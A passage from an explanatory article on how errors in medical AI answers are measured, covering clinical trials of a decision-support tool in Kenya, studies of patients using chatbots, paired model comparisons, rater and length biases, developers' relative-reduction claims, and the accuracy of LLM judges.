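The physicians who judged the visits did not agree closely, with kappa between 0.22 and 0.29. They also saw only the written record, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may reflect better documentation rather than better care. That would help explain why history-taking improved most. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study, selected the physician reviewers and took part in the analysis.

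Patients' reports showed no clear benefit. When Penda telephoned them eight days later, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that chance could explain. Only about 39% of patients answered. The published reductions imply that physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. Without the tool, then, treatment errors were more than ten times as common as reports of not feeling better. Most minor illnesses get better whatever the clinician does, and many of the errors may have been omissions such as a missing follow-up plan.

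Patients whose clinician had prescribed an inappropriate medicine sought care elsewhere less often afterwards (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate medicines (12.3%), the opposite of what one would expect from an error count. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were more satisfied when they got the medicine they wanted. An unnecessary antibiotic can please the patient and still be an error, because it can cause side effects and promote resistant bacteria, which a follow-up call after eight days would seldom detect.

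A later trial, run between April and July 2025, was designed to measure patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 Penda clinicians to work with or without an almost identical tool and followed their patients for 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis.

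| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Hospital admission or death | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, possibly because some clinics supplied far more patients to one group than to the other. An expert panel that reviewed 2,000 of the visits again judged the records better with the tool, with the odds of a better rating about 1.7 times as high for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan.

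The trial rules out a large benefit, but it does not show that the errors were harmless, and it leaves open whether a modest fall in judged errors produces a modest improvement in health. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which is a far larger fall than the earlier results gave reason to expect. If every treatment failure came from a treatment error, and failures fell by the same 13% as errors had, the failure rate would fall from 2.0% to about 1.75%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that, the researchers would have needed roughly 130,000 patients, allowing for the fact that patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, but they had fewer than 10,000.

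The trial also has data on how often clinicians act on what a model writes. The expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and judged 42 (4.2%) unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed 19.5% of these alerts fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all. Most of the alerts were sound, so clinicians in this clinic network ignored good advice more often than they received bad advice. The panel considered the clinician's decision to follow or not follow the alert unjustified in 72% of cases.

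### When people use the answers

Patients who consult a model on their own can miss even more of the help it could give. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom written medical scenarios. Participants imagined themselves as the patient, named the conditions they might have and chose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had prepared the correct answers. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, such as an internet search.

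| | Named at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Models in conversation with participants | 66% to 73% |
| Participants' final answers | under 34.5% |

If clinicians had rated the models' own answers to the full scenarios and counted failure to name any relevant condition as an error, they would have found about 0.05 such errors per response. But about two thirds of the final answers from participants who used a model had this error. Participants without a model had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. The two groups were about equally likely to choose the right course of action. Participants with a model did so less than 44.2% of the time, compared with 56.3% for the models alone.

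Some of the loss occurred before the model answered. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 the participant's first message left out important information, which only seven of those participants supplied later. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar messages, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

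The rest of the loss came afterwards. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, but only 34% of these were correct, and participants were not much better than chance at picking the right ones. Of the conditions in their final answers, 38.7% were correct. A clinician rating the conversation could mark the wrong suggestions as errors, but could not record a participant's failure to recognise a correct one.

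Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients did better than the real people, and their results corresponded only weakly to the real people's results. Developers who test a model this way may therefore underestimate how often its users end up with the wrong answer.

The three models in the Oxford study are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information, but people can still fail to use a better model's advice. In 2026, Wu and colleagues gave 101 physicians some of their specialist consultations and let them use GPT-5.4 for part of the work. The physicians wrote better plans with the model than without it, but often left out appropriate recommendations that it had made. If they had adopted all its recommendations, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and GPT-5.4's own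 advice.

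## Comparing models with each other and with physicians

A hospital choosing between two models needs to know which one makes fewer errors and by roughly how much, but it doesn't need an exact error rate for either. Researchers can often estimate the difference more reliably than either rate, because many faults in the counting affect both models in the same way.

### The same questions and the same raters

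In a paired comparison, both models answer the same questions, and the same clinicians read both sets of answers without knowing which model wrote which. For each question and clinician, the researchers subtract one model's error count from the other's, then average the differences. Subtracting removes much of the variation caused by difficult questions, which tend to raise both counts, and by strict clinicians, who mark more errors in both answers.

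The earlier example of 100 responses and three raters shows how much precision this can add. Its variance components were 0.07 for questions, 0.03 for answers to the same question, 0.01 for raters and 0.20 for everything else, which gave one model's mean a variance of 0.0050. If two models had separate questions and separate raters, the difference between their means would have twice that variance, 0.0100, and a standard error of 0.10. If they share both, and each question and rater affects the two models equally, the question and rater components drop out:

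variance of the difference = 2 × 0.03 / 100 + 2 × 0.20 / 300 = 0.0019.

The standard error is then 0.044. If the models average 0.30 and 0.20 errors per response, the 95% interval around the difference of 0.10 runs from −0.10 to 0.30 with separate questions and raters, and from 0.01 to 0.19 with shared ones.

Readers can't see this gain if a publication gives only a separate interval for each model. Here those intervals would be 0.16 to 0.44 and 0.06 to 0.34, which overlap so much that a reader might conclude there was no evidence of a difference. The gain is usually smaller than in this example, because a question that is hard for one model may be easy for another.

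### What shared mistakes do to the comparison

Pairing doesn't stop raters from missing errors or making false marks. Suppose raters catch 60% of real errors and add 0.1 false marks per response, whichever model wrote it.

| | Model A | Model B | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True errors per response | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 4.0 |
| Real errors that raters catch | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 4.0 |
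| False marks | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Reported errors per response | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 2.1 |

The raters rank the models correctly, but their counts understate both the difference and the ratio between them. Missing real errors reduces the difference from 0.30 to 0.18 without changing the ratio. Marking errors that aren't there reduces the ratio from four to about two, while the difference stays the same.

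Researchers who know only the raters' sensitivity can therefore recover the true difference (0.18 / 0.60 = 0.30). To recover the ratio, they also need the false-mark rate, as in the earlier correction formula.

False marks matter more when errors are rare. If the true rates were 0.04 for model A and 0.01 for model B, the raters would report 0.124 and 0.106, and A would appear to make only 17% more errors than B.

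### When the order itself is wrong

The ranking of two models is reliable only if raters treat both alike, and answer length is a common reason they don't. A longer answer has more statements that a rater could wrongly mark as errors. If raters make one false mark per 100 sentences and catch 60% of real errors in both models' answers, the model with longer answers will receive more false marks per response on average.

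| | Long answers | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences per response | 24 | 8 |
| True errors per response | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Real errors that raters catch | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| False marks | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Reported errors per response | 0.42 | 0.32 |

The model with fewer errors looks worse because it receives 0.16 more false marks, while the other model has only 0.06 more real errors caught. Using more questions would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the ranking.

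Length can also lower the number of errors that raters report. A missing warning is easy to notice in a three-sentence reply, but a rater may assume that a two-page reply mentions it somewhere. If two models each leave out 0.5 needed points per response, and raters notice 70% of the omissions in short answers and 40% in long ones, they will report 0.35 and 0.20 omissions per response. The model with the long answers seems to omit 43% less, although both omit the same amount. HealthBench Professional (525 cases) adjusts its scores for length. *InclusionMed* (2026), which reports the adjusted score, notes that length can influence automated evaluations.

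A recognisable style can also make raters treat answers unequally. A rater who notices headings and a polite closing offer of help may guess that a model wrote the answer, and then read it with more suspicion or more trust. This is a particular problem in comparisons with physicians, whose shorter answers may already have counted against them in the study by Bologna and colleagues. Researchers can test for this by planting the same errors in model and physician answers and checking whether raters catch them equally often.

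### Four chatbots and 222 questions from patients

Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, used a paired design to compare four chatbots. They asked each one the same 222 questions, such as how to treat a baby with a high fever. The question set, called HealthAdvice, came from common search-engine queries. They collected the 888 responses between September and December 2024, apart from one replacement.

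Fifteen physicians divided the questions among themselves. For each question, one physician read all four answers in random order, without the chatbots' names, and classified each as acceptable or problematic. A problematic answer could be unsafe, wrong, incomplete or badly written, or fail to ask the patient for essential details.

| Chatbot | Problematic responses | Share of 222 | Mean quality, 1 to 5 |
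|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48 | 21.6% | 4.02 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 61 | 27.5% | 3.81 |
| GPT-4o | 70 | 31.5% | 3.75 |
| Llama 3 (mostly version 3.1) | 96 | 43.2% | 3.38 |

All four developers have since replaced these models, so the ranking is no guide to choosing a chatbot today. The design still keeps an unusually strict physician from skewing the comparison. If one handled the questions about pregnancy, that strictness applied equally to all four chatbots.

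Draelos and colleagues did not use the pairing in their statistical tests, though. They compared the percentages as if each chatbot had answered a separate set of questions, and found significant differences only between Llama and Claude and between Llama and Gemini. After adjustment for six comparisons, the published P values were 0.11 for Claude against GPT-4o and 0.065 for GPT-4o against Llama. The paper also reports correlations of 0.26 to 0.38 between the verdicts on any two chatbots. With those correlations, a paired test would give P values of about 0.02 to 0.04 for Claude against GPT-4o and 0.01 to 0.02 for GPT-4o against Llama, so both differences would be significant by the usual standard.

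All four chatbots gave acceptable answers to 80 questions and problematic answers to nine. If the verdicts on different chatbots were unrelated, we would expect about 49 and two. Draelos and colleagues conclude that the chatbots sometimes do poorly on the same questions. But because only one physician judged each question, some of the overlap could come from strict or lenient physicians rather than hard or easy questions.

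The ranking also depends on which faults count. Llama had by far the most problematic responses, but Draelos and colleagues call GPT-4o the least safe, with 13.5% of its responses unsafe against 13.1% for Llama and 5.0% for Claude. GPT-4o and Llama differ by a single response out of 222. Claude had 19 fewer unsafe responses than GPT-4o and 18 fewer than Llama, which is much stronger evidence of a difference.

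The study can't show whether the chatbots did worse than physicians. It defines a problematic answer as one below the level that a board-certified physician would write, but no physician wrote any answers, so each rater had to imagine what a physician would have written. Draelos and colleagues suggest that physicians probably give unsafe answers far less than 5% of the time, but acknowledge that nobody knows the real rate. Physicians' writing has errors too, as the San Francisco discharge summaries and the poisoning records showed.

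### What "70% fewer errors" leaves out

Developers often describe progress as a relative reduction, which is the fall in the error rate divided by the starting rate. A 70% reduction prevents 210 errors in every 1,000 responses if the rate falls from 0.30 errors per response to 0.09, but only seven if it falls from 0.010 to 0.003.

The number of errors behind the percentage matters as well. If an old model made ten errors in 100 responses and a new one made three, the 95% interval would run from a 92% reduction to a 9% increase. With 100 errors and 30 errors in 1,000 responses each, it would run from a 55% to an 80% reduction. (Both intervals assume that errors occur independently.)

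OpenAI's error rates for GPT-5, released in 2025, show that a percentage change means little without the starting rate. OpenAI charted three kinds of failure on HealthBench conversations. According to OpenAI, gpt-5-main succeeded GPT-4o and gpt-5-thinking succeeded o3, so those are the fair pairs to compare.

| Type of failure | GPT-4o | gpt-5-main | Reduction | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
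| Inaccuracies in difficult conversations | 15.8% | 3.6% | 77% | 12.9% | 1.6% | 88% |
| Errors in high-stakes situations | 20.6% | 1.8% | 91% | 3.4% | 0.4% | 88% |
| Failures to adjust for global health context | 13.7% | 5.3% | 61% | 6.2% | 0.0% | 100% |

The first two rows show the same 88% reduction from o3 to gpt-5-thinking, but inaccuracies fell by 11.3 percentage points and high-stakes errors by only 3.0. The size of the improvement also depends on which earlier model is used for comparison. GPT-4o's rate of high-stakes errors was about 50 times that of gpt-5-thinking, while o3's was only about eight times as high. The 0.0%, like any count of zero, doesn't rule out a small true rate.

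These rates apply only to OpenAI's questions and scoring. Draelos and colleagues object that HealthBench penalises unsafe advice only if a clinician had listed it in advance for that question, so it misses most of the ways to give bad advice. *HalluHard* (2026), a deliberately difficult test, gives gpt-5-thinking a hallucination score of 83.8 on questions about medical guidelines, where lower is better. This score can't be compared with OpenAI's 1.6, because the questions and the counting differ. Which of two models scores better can also depend on their setup. On *HalluHard*'s guideline questions, GPT-5.2-thinking scored better than Claude Opus 4.5 without web search (74.0 against 85.6) but worse with it (48.8 against 29.2).

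In May 2026 OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5.3 Instant, with GPT-5.5 Instant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT update rolls out GPT-5.5 Instant with fewer hallucinations* gives the first two results below, and SiliconANGLE (2026) gives the HealthBench scores.

| What OpenAI measured | Change from GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-5.5 Instant |
|---|---|
| Hallucinated claims, high-risk questions in medicine, law and finance | 52.5% fewer |
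| Inaccurate claims, difficult conversations that users had flagged | 37.3% fewer |
| HealthBench score, out of 100 | 49.6 to 51.4 |
| HealthBench Professional score, out of 100 | 32.9 to 38.4 |

If we count the points missing from a perfect score as errors, the HealthBench results show error reductions of about 4% and 8%. That doesn't contradict the 52.5%, because HealthBench also rewards completeness and communication, which can stay much the same while false claims become rarer. But someone who read only one of these four results would get a very different impression of the update depending on which one it was.

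### OpenAI's health figures of June 2026

The following month, OpenAI published two more pieces of evidence about health answers. For the first, it asked physicians to respond to health conversations, giving them unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians compared these responses with those from several models, reviewing 3,500 responses in all. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians and the older models on every criterion. It also found that GPT-5.5 Instant had fewer failures of certain kinds, such as missing a warning sign or not asking for needed context.

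Having physicians answer the same conversations is much better than asking raters to imagine a good physician. The result is reasonable evidence that clinicians prefer the model's written answers, but weaker evidence about errors, because the criteria also included communication and how well the response followed instructions. Many of the failures OpenAI names are omissions, which a physician writing a brief reply is more likely to make. OpenAI does not say whether the panel could tell who had written each response, or how often its members agreed.

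The physicians also did worse than the best models on HealthBench Professional. According to The Decoder, their answers scored 43.7, about the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro (43.8) and below Claude Opus 4.7 (47.0) and GPT-5.4 (48.1). OpenAI's choice of cases probably favours the physicians, since many cases came from deliberate attempts to find weaknesses in models. The scoring may favour the models, because OpenAI uses similar criteria from physicians to guide model development, while a physician writing an answer may not know what the criteria reward.

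OpenAI's second piece of evidence is the 71% fall, mentioned at the start, in the share of health responses with at least one flagged factuality issue. The fall happened over two months of ordinary ChatGPT use, and automatic monitors, not clinicians, flagged the issues. The monitors look for "possible factuality issues", which may or may not be errors. TechBriefly's *OpenAI says free ChatGPT health errors fell 71 percent* (2026) calls them errors in its headline.

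OpenAI did not publish the starting rate, an uncertainty interval, the accuracy of the monitors or what counts as a flag. So the share of flagged responses could have fallen from 10% to 2.9% or from 0.1% to 0.029%. With billions of health messages a week, chance is not a plausible explanation for the fall, but three other things could have contributed to it.

The comparison is between two periods, not between two answers to the same question, so the rate of flagged responses would fall if people asked a larger share of easy questions, even if the model had not improved. Shorter answers could also lower the rate, and OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) describes the new model's answers as "more concise". If the monitors flag 1% of claims and the average answer shrinks from 30 claims to 20, the share of responses with a flag would fall from 26% to 18%, a 30% reduction, although each claim was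 as likely to be wrong as before.

The monitors may also work less well on the new model. If they caught 60% of the old model's faulty responses but only 40% of the new one's, a true reduction of 57% would appear as 71%. If they instead wrongly flagged sound responses at the same rate in both periods, the true reduction would be larger than 71%. OpenAI could settle much of this by having clinicians check random samples of flagged and unflagged responses from both periods.

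By August 2026, OpenAI was describing a June update of GPT-5.5 Instant as its previous production model. Model comparisons often go out of date this quickly, which is one reason developers want evaluations faster than a panel of clinicians can provide.

### Language models as error counters

An LLM judge can read thousands of responses overnight, but like clinicians, it misses errors and flags errors that aren't there. Evaluators can again measure both by planting errors. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested six judges on AI agents that look up results and order drugs in simulated hospital records. From 193 correct runs (complete sequences of an agent's actions), Ghafouri made 416 faulty copies, each with one error, such as a tenfold overdose or a skipped laboratory test. Each judge assessed the correct and faulty versions separately.

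Judges that saw only the agent's final answer flagged 56% of the correct runs, and flagged the faulty ones no more often. With the full record of actions and results, they caught between 71% and 96% of the faults and wrongly flagged between 1% and 14% of the correct runs. Even so, Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of runs were faulty, only 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would point to real faults.

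Her results for two of the judges also show why comparing agents is safer than estimating each one's rate of faulty runs. Suppose 10% of one agent's runs and 5% of another's are faulty.

| | Judge gpt-oss 20B | Judge gpt-oss 120B |
|---|---|---|
| Faults caught | 71% | 96% |
| Correct runs wrongly flagged | 1% | 14% |
| First agent's runs flagged | 8.0% | 22.2% |
| Second agent's runs flagged | 4.5% | 18.1% |
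| Difference | 3.5 points | 4.1 points |

The judges' estimates of the second agent's error rate would differ fourfold, but their estimates of the difference between the agents would be almost the same. This holds only if each judge is equally accurate on both agents, and accuracy varied greatly with the type of fault. The judges were good at spotting a wrong patient or a wrong dose and much worse at spotting a misreported test result. In nine of 40 reviewed verdicts that had wrongly passed a run, the judge had noted in the explanation that the reported value contradicted the record.

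Medical training did not help the judges find faults. MedGemma 27B, a medical version of Gemma 3 27B, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, and no other judge missed any. Combining all six judges did not help much either, because they tended to miss the same faults. The faults in Ghafouri's study were planted in short tasks with definite right answers, so judges would probably do worse on a long reply to a patient.

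Judges are particularly weak at detecting omissions. Fox and colleagues gave judges pairs of clinical notes that differed by one planted error and recorded how often the judge scored the flawed note lower, with 0.50 expected by chance. Eight judge designs reached 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Detection improved when the judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The better of two such methods still detected 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones.

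A judge that catches false statements more often than omissions can rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose model C makes 0.2 false statements and 0.2 omissions per response, and model D makes 0.1 and 0.6. A judge that catches 80% of false statements and 10% of omissions would count 0.18 errors per response for C and 0.14 for D, although the true totals are 0.4 and 0.7. The judges of patient messages described earlier had a different fault; they assigned more error codes than the physician did, but to fewer drafts.

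A judge whose error counts will be averaged has to count the errors in a response correctly, not just detect that it has one. Rieff, Staab and colleagues (2026), in *Marking the Wrong Symptoms*, compared these two abilities in a study of watermarks, which alter a model's word choices to leave a hidden sign that AI wrote the text. A physician and an LLM judge independently assessed 500 answers to medical examination questions.

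| Type of error | Agreement on presence (kappa) | Agreement on counts (rank correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| Invented drugs, microbes and other terms | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Real terms used wrongly | 0.42 | 0.47 |

The judge seems about as good at counting errors as at detecting whether there are any, but this is a lenient test. When most responses have zero or one error, the two tasks are nearly the same. Rank correlation also ignores differences in totals. A judge that found twice as many errors as the physician in every response would have a perfect correlation but double the physician's average.

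For error types with low agreement, Rieff and colleagues rely on differences between answers with and without a watermark instead of absolute error levels. This is sensible because the same judge assesses the same model on the same questions, and the watermark is the only planned difference.

Comparisons between models are less reliable because judges may interpret the same rule differently. In *Systematic Scoring Differences in Large Language Model–Based Clinical Benchmarking Reveal Evaluator-Dependent Divergence* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026), two judges used the same six criteria to score four models' answers to 40 cases about blood-vessel treatment.

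| Model assessed | Score from Claude Sonnet 4.6, out of 480 | Score from GPT-4o, out of 480 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 455 | 409 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 441 | 446 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 431 | 273 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 270 | 301 |

Gemini sometimes answered about the wrong case. As judges, Claude gave these answers partial credit if the reasoning was good, and GPT-4o gave them almost none, so Gemini was close behind the leaders in Claude's scoring and last in GPT-4o's. Dinc and Ardic report that both judges separated the same two stronger models from the same two weaker ones, but Claude's score of 431 for Gemini doesn't fit that description. The study used no human raters, so it can't show which judge was closer to a clinician's view. A clinician would have good reason to prefer GPT-4o's scoring, since sound advice about another patient's aneurysm doesn't help the patient in question.

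Language models do not always favour their own answers when they act as judges, though researchers often worry that they will. Claude and GPT-4o each scored the other's answers above its own, and Ghafouri found no favouritism between related models after allowing for the type of fault. Earlier, *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* found that GPT-4o's ratings differed significantly from those of medical professionals, and suggests that GPT-4o may have recognised its own output.

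Weak judges can agree only slightly more often than chance would predict. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, three small judges had an average kappa of 0.118 when they classified the advice in the same medical answers. Agreement can be much higher on narrower tasks. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports 93.1% agreement and a kappa of 0.852 between a judge and physicians who sorted answers to patients' questions about surgery into four categories. The judge's overall assessment was also close to the physicians', neither harsher nor more lenient.

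That result may not hold for another judge or another kind of question. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* warns that agreement with experts may vary with the task, model, prompt and criteria. Before relying on a judge to compare two models, researchers should have clinicians check random samples of the responses it flagged and of those it passed, separately for each model. If they pool the two models' samples, a judge that overcounts one model's errors and undercounts the other's can look accurate on average and still rank the models in the wrong order.
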